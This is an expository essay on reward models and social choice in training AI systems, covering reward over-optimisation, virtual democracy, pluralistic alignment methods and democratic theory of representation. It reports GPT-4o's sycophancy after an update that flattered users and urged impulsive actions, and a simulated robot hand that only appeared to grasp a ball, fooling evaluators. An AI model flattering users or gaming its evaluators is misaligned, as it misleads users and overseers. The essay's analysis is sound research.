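Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with held-out human choices. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that this kind of test is informative. Reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

Accuracy tests average over ordinary responses, but optimisation favours the responses that the reward model scores highest, including those it overrates. Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one response in a thousand. A randomly drawn pair has about a 0.2% chance of containing such a response, so the flaw can lower measured accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses would select an overrated one only 1.6% of the time, but picking from 1,000 would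 select one 63% of the time. Two reward models with almost the same accuracy can therefore produce very different policies, and the difference grows with the amount of optimisation.

The seven models in *Reward Model Perspectives* and the ten that Christian and colleagues compared had all scored well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward-model accuracy. Their scores still differed widely on matters of opinion and values. Some questions about stereotypes included the possible answer that nobody could tell. One of the seven models never gave that answer the highest score, while another strongly favoured it.

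Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives the policy's usual responses nearly equal scores. A less accurate model with wider gaps between those scores may produce a better policy in the same time. Whether a reward model is good enough therefore depends on the policy it will train and on how hard the developer intends to optimise.

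### User ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes how the model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

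The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies.

Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main signal and 3 points higher on the signal from ratings. If the ratings signal has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weight is 0.5, the flattering reply scores 0.5 points higher, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though people's opinions of the two replies haven't changed.

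Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to release the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

This differs from over-optimisation in the experiments above, where the learned score rose and the true score fell. The trial suggests that users' immediate approval was real. The ratings did not capture whether people would still approve after thinking about it, or after seeing how the same model treated everyone else. The ratings also affected training only indirectly. Users could not have clicked on replies that the policy wrote during training, so OpenAI must have had some way to extend their clicks to those replies. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its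 account does not establish how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

### What the remedies restore

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. In the reinforcement-learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the reference model, the policy reached the same true score with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. A limit can keep the policy from moving past the point where the true score peaks, but it adds no information about what people want. If the limit is too tight, the policy keeps the reference model's habits, which annotators may have disliked. Developers need to check the results with people to choose the limit well.

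Another remedy is an ensemble, which scores each response with several reward models and takes their average or a pessimistic estimate. This helps when the models make different mistakes. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it, because the members often share errors. If all the members are built on Gemma, for example, they are likely to share its leaning towards communion, and averaging won't remove it. Members built on different base models should do better, but if every base model has the same leaning, the members' agreement will make a biased score look reliable.

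Ensembles and KL limits both slow the drift from what people want without collecting new human feedback. Developers can also use an ensemble to choose which comparisons to ask people about. Christiano and colleagues sent people the pairs of clips on which their reward models disagreed most. This brings human judgement to the cases where the score is least certain, although in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Selecting pairs by disagreement also can't find errors that all the models share.

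Fresh human labels do restore contact with people, because they bring the endless rally or the 3,000-word reply before someone who can reject it. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might be worth. If a developer splits reinforcement learning into k equal stages and fits a new reward model for each, their formula becomes

d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

Suppose a = 0.5, b = 0.15 and d = 10, which is close to the peak for a single reward model. One stage gains 1.5 points, and four stages gain 3.6 in total. These gains are calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that every new reward model is as good as the first. A developer who spreads a fixed labelling budget over four stages would probably get weaker reward models at the start, even if each refit also uses the older comparisons. The extra term also does not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

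Fresh labels can still fail to capture what researchers want if the annotators judge by different standards. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project that collected feedback throughout training and produced a model that mostly copied sentences from the source text. The annotators liked these summaries, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected labels in large batches between rounds of training and worked much more closely with the annotators. They accepted less fresh labels in order to get judgements closer to what they had meant to ask for.

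People can reward the wrong behavior even when they supervise training constantly. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand from the 2017 research that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned only to appear to grasp it. This fooled the people comparing the clips, so using their judgments directly as the reward, without a reward model, would have encouraged the same trick.

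## Models that stand in for separate people and groups

The remedies described so far limit how far training drifts or bring in new labels, but they still merge everyone's judgements into one score. A developer can instead fit a separate model to each person or group and combine the models only when making a decision. These stand-in models are mediated input too, because they judge cases that the people they represent have never seen. But someone has to choose how to combine them, whereas a pooled reward model follows the Borda rule without anyone having chosen it.

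### Virtual democracy

In virtual democracy, learned models of individual people vote in their place. The largest example draws on Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whom it should hit. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million of these answers from 1.3 million people to build a system that could make such choices for a car.

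The system describes each option by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of them are athletes or dogs. Each voter has a list of weights, one per feature, and an option's value to that voter is the weighted sum of its features. The researchers fitted the weights to the voter's own comparisons by assuming

P(voter prefers x to z) = Φ( w · (x − z) )

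where w is the voter's list of weights, x and z are the features of the two options, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then averaged the weights of all 1.3 million voters, and the car would choose the option with the highest value under that average. Averaging in advance matters because a car with failed brakes has no time to poll 1.3 million models.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once the voters' weights are averaged, nearly every familiar voting rule accepts the same option as a winner, so the choice among those rules doesn't matter. But the averaging has already settled the voters' disagreements before any rule is applied. If half the voters give passengers a weight of 1 and half give them −1, the average is 0, as if nobody cared. The system then has a single scoring function for everyone, so it is a simple reward model with an unusual way of pooling people. Each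 voter contributes one list of weights, however many questions they answered. But voters whose answers follow the features closely get larger weights than voters whose answers look erratic, so consistent voters count for more.

To see what averaging loses, the researchers compared the averaged model with a Borda vote among the separate models. The two chose the same option 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This compares two ways of combining models, but it can't show whether the models match the people, since nobody knows how the 1.3 million would have voted on a new dilemma.

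A simulation with 20 artificial voters gives some idea of that error. The models' collective choice was right 84.3% of the time when each voter had answered 30 comparisons, and 92.4% when each had answered 100. Moral Machine's voters had answered about 14 each. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many voters, and they cite later work that predicted choices better by sharing information across the voters' models.

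A second project had far fewer voters but much more information about each. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to hundreds of organisations such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and charity staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and their models predicted roughly 90% of their choices. When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks the organisations that could receive it, and the Borda rule combines the rankings.

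These voters knew the work and, according to Noothigattu and colleagues, answered with exceptional care. Their models also stay separate until the vote, so the charity could look up how any one person's model had ranked the options and ask that person whether it was right, which would be impossible with a pooled score.

### Why the food charity used the Borda rule

Models that stand in for people sometimes predict their preferences wrongly, so a good voting rule for these models should give the same result with the predicted preferences as it would with the real ones. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, prove that the Borda count is robust to prediction errors in this sense, but that a wide family of rules based on head-to-head majorities is not.

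For example, suppose a hundred people rank ten food pantries. Fifty-one prefer pantry A to pantry B, 90 prefer A to each of the other eight, and 70 prefer B to each of the other eight. A wins under both a rule that follows majorities and the Borda rule, which adds up each pantry's votes across its nine comparisons. Now suppose each person's stand-in has an independent 10% chance of getting any comparison wrong. About a third of the time, the stand-ins' votes will put B ahead of A, and the majority rule will then pick B because B also beats the other eight. Under the Borda rule, A leads B by 162 votes in the true rankings and by about 130 in the predictions. Random errors typically move that lead by only 13 votes, so A practically always wins.

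Errors cancel like this only if they are independent. If every stand-in underrates pantries in a district that the voters seldom visit, Borda adds up the same error nine times. The choice between two options can also still depend on which other options are in the pool, as described earlier. This is less of a problem for a food charity than for a language model, because the pool is a list of real organisations and nobody can add near-duplicates by accident.

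### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, criticise the averaging step in the Moral Machine system. They simplify the population to two groups, each made up of people who agree with one another, and represent each group's weights as a vector of length one. The angle between the vectors determines how often the groups disagree. Groups whose vectors are at a right angle disagree on half of randomly drawn pairs of options, and groups whose vectors are opposite disagree on all of them.

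The average of the two arrows, weighted by group size, lies somewhere between them. Of the cases where the groups disagree, the minority wins

(angle between the average and the majority's arrow) / (angle between the two groups' arrows)

The formula gives the following results.

| Minority's share of the population | Wins when groups disagree on 33% of cases | Wins when they disagree on 50% | Wins when they disagree on 83% |
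|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 28.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 37.4% | 25.5% |

Averaging always gives a minority less than its share of disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

Whether this is unfair depends on the alternative. If the stand-ins voted on each dilemma separately and the majority ruled, the 30% would lose every disputed case. Averaging the stand-ins' weights treats the minority better, because it lets them win cases where the majority cares little. Judged by proportionality, the standard Feffer and colleagues use, averaging falls slightly short when disagreement is moderate and badly short when it is severe.

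The bigger problem is that people can lie. Suppose 70% of people care only about how many lives the car saves, and 30% care only about sparing pedestrians. If everyone is honest, the average weights are 0.7 for lives and 0.3 for pedestrians, and the minority wins 26% of disputed cases. But if the majority reports weights of 0.90 for lives and −0.43 for pedestrians, as though it wanted to protect passengers, its false pedestrian weight cancels the minority's true one. The average then depends only on lives, and the majority wins every disputed case.

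Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can get its way by exaggerating, whatever the minority reports. The minority can exaggerate in response, and when the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, they never settle on a stable pair of reports. When they do settle, the majority always gets its way. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that people don't need to conspire to do this, as long as each person knows the group sizes and the direction of the average.

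Visitors to the Moral Machine website had little reason to lie, because their answers didn't control any real cars. The food charity's voters would have more reason, because some of them run the pantries that receive the food. The proof also assumes that people report their weights directly, but faking a consistent set of weights through dozens of comparisons takes some skill.

Two alternatives avoid the incentive to lie. One takes the median of each weight instead of the mean, but with two uniform groups the median is the majority's weight, so the minority never wins. The other is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and follows that person's model. If the system drew a new person for each dilemma, a 30% minority would win 30% of disputed cases. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that economists have long found this method unattractive because it ignores everyone except the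 person drawn. It also seems particularly hard to justify a random choice to the family of someone hit by a car.

### Representatives that write

The stand-ins discussed so far can only rank options that someone has already described in numbers. Language models can also argue, object and comment on a draft. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) ask what would make such a model a good representative of a particular person.

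An obvious answer is that it should say exactly what the person would have said, but they consider this both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because a representative can use different words without changing anything that matters. It is too lenient because small differences can add up over several rounds of discussion. They propose judging a representative by the collective outcome. A set of stand-ins represents a group well if the decisions it leads to are worth as much to the group's members as the decisions they would have reached themselves. The measure is the largest gap in expected value over all the decision procedures under consideration:

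gap = maximum over procedures of the difference between (value of outcomes with the people) and (value of outcomes with the stand-ins)

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records of 1,662 discussions in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five people wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A mediating language model drafted a statement that they might all accept, each person criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained language models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write the criticisms, given the question, the person's own opinion and the draft. For people who were not in the training data, they then had the mediating model revise the draft using these criticisms instead of the real ones.

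The revised statements were worth significantly less to the participants than the originals when the stand-ins were untrained, but about the same when they were trained, even when trained stand-ins replaced everyone in the group. In a discussion of a wealth tax, one participant had accepted the tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained stand-in made the same point, while the smaller one only agreed with the draft.

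A stand-in can pass this test without representing anyone well. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one person's criticism, the revised statement changed little, even when an untrained model wrote the replacement. They attribute this to the mediating model's tendency to disregard criticisms that differ from the rest. If a procedure ignores a dissenter, any stand-in for that dissenter will lead to the same outcome as the real person. The full definition guards against this by considering the worst case over many procedures, but the experiment used only one.

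The opinions in the experiment also came from real people, and each stand-in started with a written account of what its person thought. Another language model estimated how much each participant would agree with the new statements, and nobody asked the participants themselves. Jarrett and colleagues say that human approval would be a firmer test, and that they built the stand-ins to try out decision procedures cheaply before real use, not to replace people in real decisions.

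These stand-ins are delegates, trained to repeat what a person would say. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compared delegates with trustee models in simulated votes on American policy questions. The trustee models weighed a person's short-term and long-term interests and voted for whatever seemed best for that person. On questions where experts broadly agree, giving more weight to the long term brought the votes closer to the experts' view. On questions without such agreement, the votes moved towards the language model's default position. The trustees' independent judgement came from the same training that gave reward models built on Llama and Gemma their different leanings.

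### Augmented democracy

In an election, voters choose between candidates who each have a long list of policies. In augmented democracy, every citizen would have a software agent that votes on the policies one by one. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests whether language models could act as these agents, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Online, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

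Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and on facts such as their age, education, city and political orientation. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of facts alone. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time, and the next three were right about 70% of the time. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the language models did better than a simple rule under which left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

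These are older models, and the underlying study dates from 2024, so current models may do better. But in this test, the models predicted types of people, because each stand-in was based only on a short list of a person's traits. Two liberal 26-year-old men with master's degrees in Rio de Janeiro would get identical stand-ins, however much they disagreed. In a separate test, Gudiño-Rosero also gave a model some of each person's earlier choices, which further improved its estimates of the whole group's preferences.

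The stand-ins helped most in estimating the whole group's preferences. Gudiño-Rosero calculated how often participants chose each proposal when it came up, a measure much like a Borda score, and then tried to estimate these win rates from a small sample. Estimates from a random 5% of participants, or about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation between proposals. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions gained 7 to 10 percentage points, and the gain was small or absent once the sample exceeded about 30%.

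Thirteen people can't have supplied all of that information, so much of it probably came from what the language models had already learned about politics from text. That knowledge is useful, but it is misleading when the text doesn't reflect what people think. All six models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education. For some models, swapping the order of the proposals also changed more than 30% of the predictions.

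### When the total is right and the people are wrong

Stand-ins can produce exactly the right vote total even when each is right only 70% of the time. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people prefer one policy and 400 prefer another. If the stand-ins are wrong about 150 people on each side, the total is still 600 to 400, but 300 people have a stand-in that voted against their preference.

Errors in predicting individual votes do no harm if they cancel out in the total and the only purpose is to choose the more popular policy. They matter when someone uses the individual votes. For example, a government might use them to decide who should receive a service, or a mediator to find out which people would accept a compromise. Someone whose stand-in is right 75% of the time can expect it to get five of 20 votes wrong, and if the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 right is about 0.3%. A person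 who checked that record would have little reason to trust the stand-in, even if all 20 totals were correct.

Stand-ins that are more accurate for one group than another also distort the total. Suppose liberals and conservatives each make up half the population and disagree completely about a policy. If the stand-ins are right about 80% of liberals and 65% of conservatives, they will show the liberal position winning by 57.5% to 42.5% when the true result is a tie. A larger population does not help, because the error comes from the difference in accuracy. Publishing the accuracy for each group would at least reveal the problem.

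People also contradict themselves, so no stand-in could match every answer. The Brazilian data can't show how close 77% is to the best possible figure, because nobody asked the participants the same question twice.

### A separate reward model for each group

Modelling every person separately takes more data than most projects have, so several methods model groups instead. Gudiño-Rosero built stand-ins for Swiss political parties by using one language model to represent each lawmaker, based on that lawmaker's record in parliament from 2003 to 2023. Models of lawmakers from the same party then deliberated with each other. The resulting statements often covered more of the views within a party than its official communications did, though mainly for parties of the left and centre. Methods for training a language model usually start from annotators' comparisons rather than records like these.

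*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy for whichever group currently does worst:

maximise over π the minimum over groups g of ( average of r_g ) − λ · (KL divergence from the reference model)

Here r_g is the reward model for group g. In the example of the dog's medicine, the curt reply scores only 2 with the group that likes it less, while the sympathetic one scores at least 6 with every group, so the policy would learn to be sympathetic. The paper reports that the method raised win rates for minority groups by over 33% without harming the majority.

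The example works because it assumes everyone uses the same scale. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so shifting all of one group's scores could change which group looks worst off, and therefore which group the policy serves. The developer must choose a zero point for each group, for instance by setting the reference model's average score to zero, but can't tell from comparisons which zero point is fair. The objective also doesn't account for group size, so a group making up 1% of people could decide the outcome even if its gain were tiny and everyone else's loss were large.

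Small groups face another difficulty because they supply few comparisons. If a dataset has 20,000 comparisons and a group supplies 5% of them, its reward model has only 1,000 to learn from. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, that would have been too few to do much better than chance. The policy may then be trained hardest against the least reliable score. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz identify this weakness in MaxMin-RLHF, and in their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, the groups' reward models share most of what they learn. Elderly users, for example, may differ from others about tone but agree about what makes an explanation clear, so their reward model needs their few comparisons only to learn the difference in tone. Mukherjee and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's.

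### Matching the proportions

Another approach gives each opinion as much influence as it has in the population. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by some of the researchers behind the 2026 survey of social choice, fits a committee of reward models. For every pair of responses, the share of the committee that prefers the first should match the share of annotators who do:

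share of reward models with r(y) > r(z) = share of annotators who prefer y to z

A single Bradley–Terry score got every win rate wrong for the three replies about the dog's medicine. A committee of ten gets them all right if six members rank A first, B second and C third, and four rank B first, C second and A third. A committee of three can reproduce the Condorcet cycle in the same way. The paper proves that a small committee can represent a varied population accurately, and the method doesn't require information about who gave each answer or which groups exist.

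Because the method doesn't use records of who gave which answer, it also can't identify which preferences occur together in the same person. Suppose half the annotators prefer short replies and half prefer jokes. In one possible committee, half the members prefer short, funny replies and the other half prefer long, serious ones. In another, half prefer short, serious replies and half prefer long, funny ones. Both committees match every comparison that varies only length or only humour. If the data contain no comparisons that vary both, a committee may again match the totals without having a single member that resembles a real person.

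*Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) aims for a single policy that produces each response in proportion to the number of people who like it best. Pairwise data don't reveal that number directly, but they do limit it. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to each alternative, so the number of such people can't exceed A's lowest win rate. The method gives each response a probability proportional to this limit:

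π(y) = (lowest win rate of y) / (sum of the lowest win rates of all responses)

For the three replies, the lowest win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the policy writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, exactly matching the shares of people who rank each reply first. The policy doesn't always match these shares. If half the population ranks the replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every win rate is 50%, and the policy writes each reply a third of the time, although nobody ranks B first. The paper also proves that a group's size limits how much it can gain by misreporting, whereas the majority in the Moral Machine example could control the outcome completely.

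Proportional answers can still serve individuals badly. If 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer B, a proportional policy writes A 60% of the time, regardless of who is asking. People who prefer A get it 60% of the time and those who prefer B get it 40% of the time, so overall 52% of people get the reply they prefer. Always writing A would please 60%. The proportional policy sometimes gives the minority B, but because it has no information about which users prefer B, many of its B replies go to people who prefer A.

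All of these methods take the annotators as given. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) instead corrects who counts, borrowing from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by a lottery that meets quotas for age, education and so on. One version trains only on the annotators whom such a lottery selects. The other keeps everyone and weights each annotator by the probability p that the lottery would select them:

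loss = sum over annotators i of p_i · (loss on annotator i's comparisons)

This equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. For example, suppose a pool has 800 graduates and 200 non-graduates, in a country where 60% of people are non-graduates. A panel of 100 needs 40 graduates and 60 non-graduates, so each graduate has a 5% chance of selection and each non-graduate a 30% chance. Each non-graduate's judgement therefore counts six times as much as a graduate's. This weighting adds noise, since the weighted pool of 1,000 is only about as informative as 500 equally weighted people.

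The researchers tested the resulting models against 75 principles drawn up by a representative panel of Americans. The weighted version and the version with a selected panel both did better than unweighted training, and the one with the selected panel did best. Better representation can't easily explain the gap between the two, because the weighted version already gives each group its proper share. Both versions also still fit one score to everyone, so when perfectly representative annotators split 60–40, the minority is no better off than before.

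### Personal answers and common answers

The simplest way to stop one person's preferences from overriding another's is to give the two people different answers. In the earlier example of two equal groups with opposite favourites, this doubled average utility.

Personalised reward models try to do this with little data from each user. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of shared scores from many people's comparisons and gives each person their own weights:

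r for person i = w_i1 · (score 1) + w_i2 · (score 2) + …

Suppose the shared scores turn out to measure brevity and warmth. The curt reply scores 1 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and the sympathetic reply scores 0.4 and 1. Someone with weights of 1 and 0.2 would prefer the curt reply, by 1.0 to 0.6. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 1 would prefer the sympathetic one, by 1.08 to 0.2. The model only has to learn a few weights for a new user, so a handful of comparisons can be enough. The Moral Machine system did something close to this for each voter before it averaged the weights.

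A personal score has the usual faults of a learned score, on a smaller scale. If someone rewards flattery, their personal model will learn to flatter them, without other people's judgements to dilute the effect. The score can also combine only the qualities that the shared scores measure, so a person with an unusual preference may have no way to express it. And the developer has to keep a record of each user's tastes, which could reveal a good deal about the user.

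Many questions can't be answered differently for each person. A food donation goes to one pantry, and a car can only swerve one way. Instructions for making a poison put other people at risk, so whether an assistant provides them shouldn't depend on the user's preference. An assistant used to mark exams or screen job applicants needs to apply the same standard to everyone, whatever its user prefers. Questions of fact also have the same answer whoever asks.

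A reply's length and tone mostly affect the person who reads it, so averaging people's preferences about them creates an unnecessary conflict. A developer could instead set common limits on what an assistant will do and use personal scores to choose among the replies within those limits. Methods for combining the models of separate people and groups would then matter mainly for setting the limits.

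It is harder to decide whether replies to political questions should suit each reader. A reply about immigration that suits the reader's opinions affects only that reader at first, but millions of such replies could leave people with different beliefs about the same country. People might reasonably want a common standard of balance, even if each of them would prefer the more agreeable answer. Comparisons of single replies show what each person wants to read, so they can't reveal what that person wants everyone else to read.

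Some decisions that a group makes together can still be divided over time. A charity that makes hundreds of deliveries a year could send a proportional share of them to the pantries a minority prefers, so proportional methods would be more useful to it than they are for a single reply. A rule about what an assistant must refuse is harder to divide. If an assistant refused a dangerous request 60% of the time because 60% of people wanted it refused, anyone determined to get the answer could get it by asking repeatedly.

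## The democratic argument for direct input

When one rule has to apply to everyone, people may care who made it as well as whether it suits them. That gives them a reason to object to a reward model even if its scores are accurate. On this view, an AI system should be trained on people's own judgements rather than a model's estimate of them.

### The argument in three premises

1. People affected by an AI system have a claim to shape how it behaves.
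2. An intermediary that interprets people's judgements, or extends them to new cases, can put its own judgement in their place.
3. A reward model is such an intermediary, and the people affected have neither authorised it nor any means of holding it to account.

The conclusion of the democratic argument is that direct input is more faithful to people than a reward model's scores are. With direct input, a person's verdict on an output counts only for that output.

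This argument is reconstructed from the claims of different authors, some of whom would reject its conclusion. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) holds that the preferences of the people an AI system will affect should ideally count in training it, but recommends better sampling and voting rules, not direct input. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) raises the worry about intermediaries. It argues that every method of finding out what a group wants builds in assumptions about what makes a result representative, and that the method's designers rarely state them. The third premise applies Pitkin's tests of authorisation and accountability, both of which a reward model fails.

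Experimental evidence also supports the second premise. Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical comparisons scored differently depending on the language model they were built on.

"Faithful" in the conclusion must mean that people have authority over the result. If it meant accurate prediction, the premise about authorisation would be irrelevant, since a model that nobody authorised can still predict well. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that direct input has no intermediaries of its own.

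### The case against representatives

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) offers the most uncompromising support. In the chapter *Deputies or Representatives*, he argues that nobody can represent a people's will, because a will "is either the same, or other; there is no intermediate possibility". He writes in an earlier chapter that a people can hand over its power "but not the will". In his view, elected deputies are only stewards, and a law that the people have not ratified in person is void. He thought the English were free only while they were electing Parliament.

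On this view, making a reward model more accurate would not help, because its score for a new reply estimates what people would want, and nobody has yet decided anything about that reply.

Participatory democrats add that taking part in politics is good for citizens themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Barber considered representative institutions to be oligarchic and opposed to "strong democracy". In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2025) trace the idea that political activity is part of a good life to Aristotle.

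But Rousseau's argument fits direct feedback on outputs less well than it seems to. He separates making the law from carrying it out, and says the people can and should have representatives for carrying it out. Deciding whether one reply about a dog's medicine is acceptable looks more like applying a rule than making one. RLHF reverses Rousseau's division of labour, because annotators judge particular replies and the reward model derives a general pattern from them, which is the nearest thing to a law. If people judged every output themselves, they would do even more of the work Rousseau gives to representatives and still have no vote on a general rule.

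Rousseau also doubted that a people could keep ruling itself directly unless its city was very small. He admitted that Greek citizens had time to assemble partly because slaves did their work. The political theorist Bernard Manin points out that even in Athens, the Assembly had only limited powers and the city chose magistrates by lottery.

### The case for representatives

Madison thought that direct democracy had no way to stop a majority with a shared interest in harming others. He wrote that nobody is allowed to judge their own case, but when a law concerns private debts, creditors and debtors are both the parties and the judges, so the larger side can be expected to win. If tenants outnumber landlords among an assistant's users, and users vote on its replies about disputed deposits, the winning replies may well exaggerate tenants' rights. Madison hoped that elected representatives would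 look beyond such interests, but he warned that schemers might win office and then betray the public.

Nadia Urbinati, another political theorist, argues that representatives' main task is to disagree on their constituents' behalf, not to add up interests. This takes a passionate commitment to the constituents' cause and some independence of judgement. David Plotke argues that the opposite of representation is exclusion, not participation. Someone too busy, too young or too ill to vote gains nothing from a direct vote.

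Plotke also warned against treating competitive elections as the test of democracy. He thought this emphasis partly reflected the West's wish to distinguish itself from the Soviet bloc. The encyclopedia adds that some authoritarian governments now hold elections while harassing the opposition and denying it media coverage. Similarly, a developer could let users vote between two reward models, but the vote would confer very little authority if the developer had picked both models and controlled what users knew about them.

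These arguments give good reasons to want representatives who listen to objections, argue with one another and can lose their positions. They don't justify using a conventional reward model as an intermediary, because it only adds up comparisons. If most annotators were tenants, the model could favour tenants in every deposit dispute, including those no annotator had seen.

### Annotators are seldom the people affected

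The premise that affected people have a claim to give input does not give annotators a claim merely because they are annotators. Conitzer and colleagues list where earlier projects found their annotators, including the online labour markets Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Suppose a contractor in one country judges replies about disability benefits in another. The contractor gives direct input but has no stake in the answer. A reward model fitted to the judgements of a good sample of claimants could represent claimants more faithfully than the contractor would by judging every reply.

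The system also affects many people who never use it. If someone asks an assistant how to poison a neighbour, the neighbour has far more at stake than the user and will never see the reply. Conitzer and colleagues note that small children and animals may need others to speak for them.

Reaching all these people requires some form of representation. Conitzer and colleagues suggest sampling methods like those used for citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect their representatives. Another option is liquid democracy, in which people can delegate their vote to someone they trust, who can delegate it again. The first premise therefore supports better representation more than it supports direct input.

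The argument is stronger when the stakes are higher. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses its coercive power than when someone sets conversational norms for a chatbot. A person who dislikes one assistant's jokes can switch to another, but someone claiming government benefits can't switch away from the AI system used to assess them.

### Who sets the question and counts the votes

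Direct votes have intermediaries too. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same votes produce a different winner under each of three rules. Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The third rule, ranked pairs, uses head-to-head majorities. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Since these majorities form a cycle, the rule drops the narrowest, A's win over B, and B comes first.

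Setting the order of votes can be just as powerful. This is called agenda control, the power to shape a decision by choosing what people vote on and when. Suppose a chair holds two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C faces A first, C wins and then loses to B. A chair who knows the rankings can therefore make any of the three options win.

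The developer of a language model has more control over the agenda than any committee chair. It picks the prompts, so it can avoid subjects where it would dislike the answers. Its own model usually writes the responses, and people can choose only among the responses they are shown. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could write the reply they would prefer, which would reduce this control somewhat. The developer also words the question, which can change the answers.

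Per-instance feedback also needs a rule for combining people's judgments, even without a separate model to apply it. In the earlier example, a hundred people judge two replies about their dog's medicine. If they rate the replies on a scale and training uses the ratings as rewards, the sympathetic reply earns more on average, 6.8 against 5.0. If they instead see both replies and approve only the one they prefer, the curt reply wins 60 to 40. Both methods count as direct input because each person's own verdict is the reward, but the developer's choice between them determines which reply wins.

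Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective will does not exist apart from the procedure used to find it. Opinion polls assume that a small random sample can stand for the whole population. Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, treats a statement as representative if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they can give different results. Revel and Pénigaud quote Manin's remark that opinion polls revived the ideal of direct democracy because they seemed to show what people wanted "without any adulterating mediation".

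Some intermediaries are still better than others. Anyone can recount the 23 ballots above in a few minutes and see that the choice of rule decided the winner. Lazar and Manuali stress that people who lose under an ordinary voting rule can inspect the function that turned votes into a result, whereas people who lose because of a language model's output can't. Although every method needs some intermediary, the second premise remains a good reason to prefer ones that people can check.

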